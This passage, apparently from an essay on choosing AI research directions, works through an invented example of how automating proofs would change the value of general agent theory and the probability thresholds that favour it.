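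In the invented example, the best choice of research depends heavily on the share of time that proving takes. If proving takes a fifth of the work in general theory, reducing that time to zero would raise progress from 4 to 5. Research on agents in general would then be best when the chance of a new architecture exceeded about 57%, down from 86%. If proving takes half of the work, progress would rise to 8, and the threshold would fall to 20%. This calculation favors general theory because it leaves the other two rows of the table unchanged. Kearns and Roth study the theory of machine learning, and the tools they describe can also speed up proofs about neural networks.
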